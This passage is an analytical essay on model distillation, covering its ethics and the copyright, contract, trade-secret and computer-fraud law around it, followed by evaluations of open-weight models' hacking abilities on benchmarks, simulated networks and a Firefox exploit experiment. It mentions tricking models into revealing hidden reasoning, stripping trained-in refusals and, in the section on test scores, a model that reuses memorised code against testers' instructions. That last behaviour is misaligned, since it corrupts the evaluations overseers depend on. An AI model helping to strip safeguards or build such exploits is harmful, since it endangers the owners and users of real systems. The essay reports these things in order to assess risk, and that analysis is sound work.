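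In the next case, a start-up pays for a million answers under its own name. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, according to Fudan University, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $7,000. A frontier American model would cost more, but the fee would still cover only the use of the answers. The provider would probably have charged far more for the right to train a competitor on them, so paying the fee doesn't excuse a breach of the terms. But if the provider had sold the start-up training rights to the same answers, nobody would have a complaint against either company.

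Finally, suppose a firm that the provider refuses to serve opens 25,000 false accounts and collects a million answers. Each account averages only 40 answers, so it can pass for an ordinary customer's. The firm has taken away the provider's choice about whom to deal with, and would have done so even if it had used the answers to run a help desk instead of training a model.

| How the firm gets the answers | If it only uses them | If it trains a competing model on them |
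|---|---|---|
| Own name, training allowed | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Own name, training forbidden | Nothing wrong | Broken agreement |
| False accounts | Deceit | Deceit, usually with a broken agreement |

When someone uses false accounts to collect a model's outputs, the wrong is getting access by deception. Collecting more outputs makes the deception more serious, but volume alone isn't deceptive. A company that buys a hundred million of Claude's answers with permission to train on them deceives nobody, while a student in Shanghai who gives a false address to read a thousand answers deceives Anthropic a little.

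The start-up that breaks the provider's terms is a harder case, because it got access honestly and its only fault was to learn from the answers in a way the provider had forbidden. Whether that is wrong depends on whether a seller should be able to forbid such learning, a question on which European and American judges disagreed in the SAS litigation. A promise is normally binding, but a start-up makes this one less freely if all the leading providers demand it, because it then has no alternative.

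Another objection is to the learning itself, and it applies even if the developer told no lies and broke no promises. Suppose a developer finds a million of a model's answers posted online, trains a competing model on them and gives it away. The original provider may lose money that would have paid for its next model. Artzi (2026) writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". This objection doesn't make the developer a thief, but, as with boat hulls, it gives lawmakers a reason to consider a limited restriction.

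### What each side wants and stands to gain

Lambert and Fedasiuk both accept distillation as a technique and condemn deception, but they disagree about how to respond. Lambert wants to call the Chinese companies' conduct "jailbreaking" or "abuse", so that people don't associate the word "distillation" with wrongdoing. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) describes the campaign against distillation as regulatory capture and argues that Anthropic should be able to secure its own API if its technology is as powerful as it says. That argument is weak, since a bank that can't prevent every fraud may still reasonably call the police. Lambert also has a stake in the outcome, because he has worked on the partly distilled Olmo models. Fedasiuk favours sanctions mainly because he thinks Chinese models are taking markets from American companies and creating security risks.

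The closed laboratories object to more than fraud. Google called distillation "intellectual property theft" in a report acknowledging that people could do it through legitimate API access, according to Futurism's *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission*. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to competitors using it to acquire its models' abilities cheaply, so it would presumably still object to a rival that distilled them under its real name. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* that China is in effect stealing the models' weights. That description is wrong, because a distiller never obtains the weights.

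Many of these positions match the financial interests of those who hold them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from closed models and that both were preparing to go public. Amodei denies that protecting American companies from competition has ever been his goal. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every new model that needs them. The Chinese companies gain cheap training data if distillation goes unpunished, and the Fudan University article takes their side. It cites the coding model Composer 2 as an example of Americans distilling a Chinese model, although the American company behind it had built directly on Kimi K2.5's published weights.

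Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has made the debate shallow on all sides, including among academics like himself, whose research depends on open models. He is more concerned about who will pay for these models. Volunteers can write open-source software mostly by giving their time, but training a large model also takes expensive chips and electricity.

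## The law on training with another model's outputs

A provider that wants to sue a company for distilling its model has to do so under copyright, contract, trade-secret or computer-fraud law, because distillation alone isn't grounds for a suit. Each of these requires proof of something different. The accusers are American, so American law matters most, though European law differs on a few points.

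### Copyright in machine-written text

Copyright would suit providers best, because it binds everyone, including people who never used the provider's service. But the provider would have to own the copyright in its model's answers, and it almost certainly doesn't.

American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the US Copyright Office for refusing to register a picture that he said his machine had made on its own. A federal court in Washington ruled against him in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025. Thaler had claimed no creative role, so the case left open how much a person must contribute. In an example from the Copyright Office's guidance, someone asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system chooses the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no copyright. A person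 who substantially rewrites it can hold copyright in what they added.

If anyone owns part of Claude's answer, it is more likely to be the customer than Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that most providers didn't claim ownership of outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic transferred to the user whatever rights they had in the output, "if any", and Google said it wouldn't claim the content. Anthropic made its transfer conditional on the user's obeying its terms, so a distiller who broke them might not receive any rights. But if the answers were never protected by copyright, Anthropic would have no copyright in them either.

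### What the terms forbid

Without copyright protection, providers have to rely mainly on their terms of use. The table summarises the clauses on training other models as Henderson and Lemley quoted them. Companies revise these terms often.

| Terms | Rule on training with the outputs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | No models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic (2024) | No competing products or services, "including" training any AI model |
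| Google, Gemini API (2024) | No models that compete with the service |
| Microsoft Copilot (2024) | No creating, training or improving any other AI service |
| Llama 2, open-weight (2023) | No improving any other large language model |
| Llama 3.1, open-weight (2024) | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, open-weight (2024) | No creating or improving another foundational generative model |

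Small differences in wording can change what these clauses allow. Under OpenAI's clause, a company could presumably train a model to sort its own mail, since that doesn't compete with OpenAI. Microsoft's clause might forbid it. Anthropic's is ambiguous, because "including" could mean that training any model counts as competing, or only that training a competing one does. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, quotes a narrower version of OpenAI's terms, which bars using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models".

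Another weakness of the open-weight licences is that copyright may not protect the weights. The owner of a program can attach conditions to its licence because copying the program without permission would infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify for copyright, because weights are purely functional numbers set by an algorithm. They distinguish weights from compiled software, which the law protects, because people write the code that is compiled but nobody writes the weights. A developer could argue that its weights contain memorised text that it owns, but that would help the authors who are suing it for copying their books. When Meta's first Llama model leaked, the company sent copyright notices to sites hosting it, then gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

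### Whether a court would enforce them

To win a contract case, a provider first has to show that the distiller agreed to the terms. This is usually easy, because American courts accept a conspicuous link or a ticked box as evidence of agreement, and Anthropic requires Claude users to accept its terms when they open an account. It is harder if someone collected the answers without an account. In January 2024 a California judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had scraped public pages from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

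A distiller can then argue that copyright law overrides the contract. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state claims that amount to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, since a company could otherwise use its terms to restrict material that Congress had left free to copy.

Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a database's licence, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage* reports that most federal appeals courts take this view, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2022 against Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics.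 Genius didn't own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying the transcriptions, and it sued Google for displaying them in search results. The court held that the suit was in substance a copyright claim and rejected it.

Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly like the dispute between Genius and Google. That comparison seems too close, because Google showed people the same transcriptions that Genius did, while a distiller rarely republishes the teacher model's answers. A ban on training a competing model also seems a little less like copyright, since it limits what customers may do with text as well as whether they may copy it.

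Two judges of the same California court have also reached opposite results. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed the social network X's claims over the scraping of public posts. X didn't own the posts, and he thought its terms would create a "private copyright system". He objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from contracts that sophisticated companies negotiate with each other. His reasoning would therefore be less helpful to a large customer that had negotiated its own agreement with OpenAI.

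In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's suit against Anthropic back to state court. Reddit says Anthropic breached its user agreement by scraping users' posts to train Claude. Thompson rejected Anthropic's argument that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts may hear, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains. She did not decide whether Anthropic had broken the agreement. The argument was awkward for Anthropic, which relies on its own terms to stop distillation. If other judges follow Thompson, Anthropic will find it harder to defend its scraping but easier to sue distillers.

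A valid contract can contain an unenforceable clause. Providers can generally refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts are more suspicious when a company sells to a customer on condition that the customer won't compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court held that a software licence forbidding competition for 99 years was a misuse of copyright. Henderson and Lemley think the bans on competing models are the least likely of AI companies' terms to survive in court.

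A provider would also have to prove damage. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports Alsup's reminder that a breach of contract without damage isn't actionable in California. A distiller may have paid full price for every answer, so the provider would need to show some other loss. It would be hard to prove, for example, that customers left for the student model because of what that model had learned from the provider's answers.

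Contracts also bind only those who agree to them. If a customer posts a million of GPT's answers online and someone else trains on them, OpenAI may have a claim against the customer, but the second developer never agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley call such terms a "mirage", which is fair in that situation. It seems too strong for a competitor that opened an account in its own name, since most appeals courts would not find the contract preempted.

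### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out. To win a claim, the owner must also show that someone obtained, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. Federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a secret but expressly excludes reverse engineering. A carmaker can take a rival's car apart, for example, but can't pose as a supplier to get the drawings.

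False accounts help a provider prove improper means, but they don't make the model's answers secret, since every customer can read them. A distiller never gets the weights, so the provider would have to rely on Fedasiuk's argument that the secret is the model's behaviour as a whole. Just Security says that whether systematically collected outputs qualify as a trade secret is a "novel question".

The most helpful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. That is almost 11 million a day, more than three times the peak Anthropic reported for Alibaba. The Eleventh Circuit said that anyone could look up quotes by hand, but that it might be improper to use a bot to take more than any human could. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation,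 though it knows of no published decision on the question.

Compulife's quotes, however, reproduced part of a database it had already compiled, whereas Claude composes most of its answers on request. A judge would therefore first have to accept that a million answers reveal a secret that existed before anyone asked for them.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the terms of use take away the right to reverse-engineer. The newsletter legallayer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, argues that the right belongs to people who own a product outright, while an API customer only has permission to use a service on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley argue that standard terms shouldn't be able to cancel a freedom that trade-secret law deliberately protects. Courts are split on contracts that forbid reverse engineering. On European law, *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* argues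 that outputs can hardly be called confidential when thousands of users can see them. It adds that the EU's trade-secrets directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it.

A hidden reasoning trace fits the definition of a secret much better. The provider withholds it from all customers, and competitors want it. As early as 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its reasoning, which is some evidence that the company took steps to protect the traces. Those steps only have to be reasonable, so one clever prompt that gets past them doesn't destroy the secret. OpenAI would have a weaker case if ordinary requests often produced the trace. It would also have to explain what was valuable in the material taken, which it might be able to do for 100,000 traces on hard programming problems but not for the working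 for 17 × 24.

Trade-secret law can also apply to people who never contacted the provider. Anyone who acquires a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. Beck Reed Riden asks how this would apply to a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the developer distilled it from another model without permission. A company that adopted Kimi K3 after July 2026 had probably heard the government's accusation against Moonshot, but an accusation does not necessarily give a company reason to believe it. It is also unclear what remains secret once anyone can download the weights.

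### False accounts and barred regions

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Some courts once applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who may use a system don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who signs up honestly for a model and trains a competing one on its outputs may have broken a contract but hasn't violated the Act.

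Fedasiuk treats a breach of terms as usually a civil matter, but places schemes built on invented identities and systematic evasion under the hacking and wire-fraud laws. According to Just Security, unauthorised access may be a more direct charge than theft of trade secrets. A distiller could reply that the provider's system granted the account access, but that defence becomes weak once the provider has banned the distiller. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after the site had told it to stop and tried to block it. The networks that Anthropic described in February replaced banned accounts within hours.

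Using a model from a barred region is less clearly a crime. A term of service barring people in China from using Claude is a contractual limit, like the ones in *Van Buren*. A block on Chinese internet addresses is more like a locked gate, and a user who connects through a proxy in Singapore has gone around it. But the same reasoning would apply to a student in Shanghai who used a proxy for homework help, and judges may hesitate to treat her as a criminal.

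Tricking the model probably isn't hacking either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish between stealing a password and wording a question to get an unwanted answer, though they cite researchers who think some attacks on a model's safeguards might count as hacking. Someone with a legitimate account who gets a model to reveal its hidden reasoning trace could therefore face a trade-secret claim without having broken the hacking law.

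Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying. A distiller who paid for access doesn't necessarily have a defence, since the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the liar didn't mean to cause a loss. But a chatbot's answers may not count as the provider's property when the provider's terms give them to the user. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the property obtained was computing time.

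Websites have recently tried suing scrapers under a different law, which forbids getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. According to ZwillGen's *Alternative Data*, this approach avoids preemption. Reddit and YouTube creators can use the law because people made their posts and videos, but AI providers mostly can't because their models' answers aren't copyrighted.

### A reseller's accounts and a paying customer

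Suppose a developer in Hangzhou pays a reseller for a million of Claude's answers, which the reseller obtains through thousands of accounts with invented names. Anthropic's September report described similar traffic. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* describes that traffic as coming from 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Now suppose an insurer in Ohio buys a million answers under its own name and uses them to train a small model to sort its customers' letters.

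| Branch of law | Developer using the reseller | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No claim over ordinary answers | No claim over ordinary answers |
| Contract | Good claim against the reseller, uncertain against the developer | Depends on the wording, with little or no damage |
| Trade secrets | Plausible for hidden traces, doubtful for ordinary answers | Very weak |
| Computer access and fraud | Serious claim if the developer knew of the false accounts | None |

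The developer accepted no terms, so Anthropic would have to argue that the reseller acted on the developer's behalf or that the developer induced the reseller to break its terms. What the developer knew matters even more for the fraud claim. A Chinese AI company almost certainly knows that Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it might say it thought the reseller had a legitimate source. Messages about replacing banned accounts would make that hard to believe. If the developer is in China, American prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone to trial.

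The insurer's only real risk is a breach-of-contract claim. Its model competes with Claude in the sense that the insurer will stop paying Anthropic to sort letters, which it was always free to do. The risk grows if the insurer starts selling the model to other insurers. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a similar dispute over a legal database. Fastcase licensed its data to Alexi and now alleges that Alexi broke the licence by using the data to train and run a competing research service. Before the suit, Alexi denied any breach.

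### What courts have left open

No lawsuit by a model provider over unauthorised distillation was publicly known by December 2026, although a recent or sealed complaint could have been missed. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no suit against the companies it accused. The closest case found is *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in February 2025. According to Rutgers, OpenEvidence alleges that a Canadian competitor used crafted prompts to extract data from OpenEvidence's AI system, and is suing for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. That claim concerns extracting hidden information from a model, which is narrower than a claim about training on its answers.

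Distance explains the lack of lawsuits in some cases, but not in all. OpenAI could easily sue Musk's xAI, an American company that he admitted had partly distilled OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies also hold back because they scrape other people's websites. A ruling that terms of use are enforceable could be expensive for them, and a ruling that they aren't would leave them with little protection.

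The law clearly forbids breaking into a provider's servers to copy its weights, or using a stolen password to reach its model. It clearly allows a company to distil its own models, or someone else's with permission, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. No court has decided whether a provider can enforce a ban on training competing models, whether a model's behaviour or hidden reasoning is a trade secret, or whether distilling through false accounts is a crime. The false-accounts claim is probably the easiest of these to prove, because a prosecutor who charges the lie about identity doesn't have to prove that anyone trained a model on the answers. A distiller accused of stealing trade secrets can say that it used the answers only to test its own model, and outsiders can rarely show otherwise.

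## What open-weight models can do, and the argument for restricting them

A developer can build a model without copying anyone and still end up with one that is good at breaking into computers. The case for keeping such a model's weights private, called the restriction argument here, has four premises:

- P1: Some open-weight models can, or soon will, materially help people cause serious harm.
- P2: Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can keep the safeguards in place or undo the release.
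- P3: The added harm outweighs what openness brings.
- P4: A restriction would keep the weights from people who would misuse them.

The conclusion is that governments or developers should restrict releases above some capability level.

The argument needs all four premises. If filters could travel with the weights, P2 would be false, and a developer could publish a dangerous model without much worry. P4 would be false if a developer abroad were about to publish an equally capable model, because a ban at home would then achieve little. Some people who take the danger seriously reject P4. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk, and calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

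P1 requires only that people with the model can do serious harm that they couldn't do unaided, or can do it much more cheaply or often. A lock-picking manual materially helps a burglar even if the library has three more like it. Whether the burglar needed that particular copy is a question of marginal risk, which belongs to P3. The evidence for P1 is much better for hacking than for biological weapons.

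### Tests on hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was published in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws in websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

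GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

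Together, these results put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with other tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6 but well below those of the strongest American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from making the program crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

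Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had rated GLM-5.2 more highly, finding it comparable to leading American models. But the companies tested it on investigating security incidents and finding flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack is often much harder.

ExploitBench scores can mislead because they include partial credit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. However, K3 did not reach the final milestone, which gives an attacker control of the target, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

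On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. They had switched off the American models' external safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results from those models.

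### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights after a two-week delay for safety work. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview, the model it had kept from general release in April because of its hacking skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe GLM-5.3 as similarly good at building complete attacks without help. It built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be

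$$\sqrt{0.129 \times 0.871 \times \tfrac{2}{410}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The actual difference is 1.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks from one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored zero on the same measures.

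Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws in isolated copies of real software. Kumari (2026) writes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in one session the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page. A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's.

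Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when a free competitor looks dangerous. Still, CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports Anthropic's main finding, since Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. But Mythos Preview was probably no longer the best closed model by then. In the July test of K3, the best American models took full control on about half of the ExploitBench flaws, while Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts. The gap may be due to different testing conditions, much better closed models released since Mythos Preview, or both.

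The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, in 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, though not necessarily reliably. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, which were not identical, closed models completed 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular first saw similar progress among closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. That suggests open-weight models are further behind closed ones on long attacks than on building a single exploit, as AISI also found for GLM-5.2.

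According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A model can therefore become much better at hacking within two months without new pre-training. This complicates the argument for restriction, because a limit based on model size or pre-training compute would have treated the two models alike, and distinguishing them requires testing what each can do.

### How many months open models trail

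All these comparisons estimate the capability gap, the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. The researcher Sebastian Raschka has calculated this gap for general ability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that Raschka noted the day each model's weights became public, then looked back for a publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Raschka used one fixed version of a general index because the usual index changes too often to compare old and new models fairly.

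CAISI also estimates overall ability from tests of software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

| Open-weight model | Ability | Gap | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
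| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days | Raschka |

A single model's gap can vary by several months between tests. K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index but did not gain full control through any of the ExploitBench flaws. The very small gap for K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December, is therefore a poor guide to how well it can hack.

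The gap in general ability has not narrowed steadily either. Raschka put it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and 175 for Amazon's more recent Ergo. In September the non-profit Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Epoch AI's estimate was similar, at four months.

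The gap on release day is the smallest it will be until the next good open-weight model appears. When K3.1 Pro was released, it equalled the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Fable 5.1 was 93 days old and the newer Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so the gap to the best model inside a laboratory may be larger.

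AISI considers the gap useful because it gives people who defend computers time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April for this purpose, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. The gap is also relevant to the words "soon will" in P1. If AISI's range still holds, open-weight models will match the hacking skills of December 2026's closed models between April and July 2027. But AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, and an average of past gaps can't predict what any particular developer will release.

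### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. The model starts with access to the network, whereas a real attacker must first gain it, for example by stealing an employee's password. K3's one success in ten is therefore better evidence of what it could do to a small firm's neglected network than to a bank's.

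Memorised code also makes the test scores less reliable. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the testers told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

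Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact, although an attacker with the weights could remove them. The refusals probably made little difference to the exploit scores, because GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit-building task in CAISI's safeguard test.

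Older evidence for P1 was much weaker. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1 scored over 90% on difficult questions about attacking computers. A model that can answer questions about attacks may not be able to carry one out, so the simulated networks and ExploitBench are more informative.

### Real software and real costs

An experiment with the Firefox browser came closer to a real attack. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, it publishes the repaired code some time before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. Someone who merely opened a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

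The experiment is the best public evidence for P1 because the software was real and widely used, nobody had planted the flaws, and the model worked autonomously. But it covered only one part of a crime. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page before they updated their browsers, avoid detection, and profit from the theft.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that focusing on the hardest step misses how cybercrime works. Criminals already buy access to hacked networks, attack tools and payment services from one another, and no single task holds most of them back. Saxe expects the larger change to come from private AI agents that help with many ordinary tasks, so that one person can supervise several break-ins at once. If that is right, even GLM-5.2 may be able to do a lot of harm without Mythos-level skill. But this is a forecast that the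 tests of exploit-building can't confirm.

Tom's Hardware objects that few criminals could afford to run GLM-5.3 privately. It estimates that eight suitable chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens on rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

That estimate seems much too high for a competent attacker. It assumes that the chips produce one stream of text, but such hardware normally handles many requests at once. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus. Those totals presumably include input text, which costs less than output. A criminal who used a developer's service would also give up some privacy. But even thousands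 of dollars is not much to a gang that extorts companies.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for amateurs. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Someone with a gaming computer can't run anything like GLM-5.3 at home, though they might rent access to it.

### Biological weapons

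The biological evidence is much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models in the test. But the test measured only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed but wrong answer could waste an attacker's time.

P1 depends on whether an open-weight model contains dangerous knowledge that an untrained person could use. Its willingness to answer is also the wrong thing to measure, since someone with the weights can train away the refusals. GLM-5.2 has broad scientific knowledge, scoring 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly below Mythos Preview. But those questions have short, checkable answers, while making a weapon requires obtaining materials, doing delicate laboratory work and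 recognising mistakes.

A more convincing test would give two comparable groups of beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and let only one group use the model. If that group succeeded far more often, the result would support P1. If both groups failed at the same practical step, the information the model provides would matter less.

Good results in hacking tests can't fill this gap. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A model can practise hacking on a computer and see immediately whether an attack worked, but it can't get the same feedback on an experiment with living organisms. For biology, then, P1 rests mostly on the possibility that open-weight models will acquire dangerous skills. Some people will think that possibility is enough because the potential harm is so large.

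### Use in real attacks

Public evidence that people have misused open-weight models is harder to interpret than the test results. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that specialised hacking models, such as Xanthorox AI, were appearing on darknet forums in early 2025. An advertisement on such a forum is evidence of demand, but criminals exaggerate what they sell, and an advertisement doesn't show that anyone used the product successfully.

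The allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses are evidence of a broken licence more than of any particular harm.

Some of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks used a closed model, Claude. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports, one about criminals who used it to break into organisations and one about an espionage campaign in which it did much of the work. The reports make P1 more plausible because they show that attackers will use a capable model when they can get one, and that it helps them against real targets. An open-weight model with similar skills could presumably help them too.

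These cases also became known because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Z.ai receives no record of it, and the victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model wrote the attacker's code. Investigators may learn which model was used only if they seize the machines or the attacker makes a mistake. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare, though that doesn't justify assuming it is common.

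## Whether a released model can be kept safe

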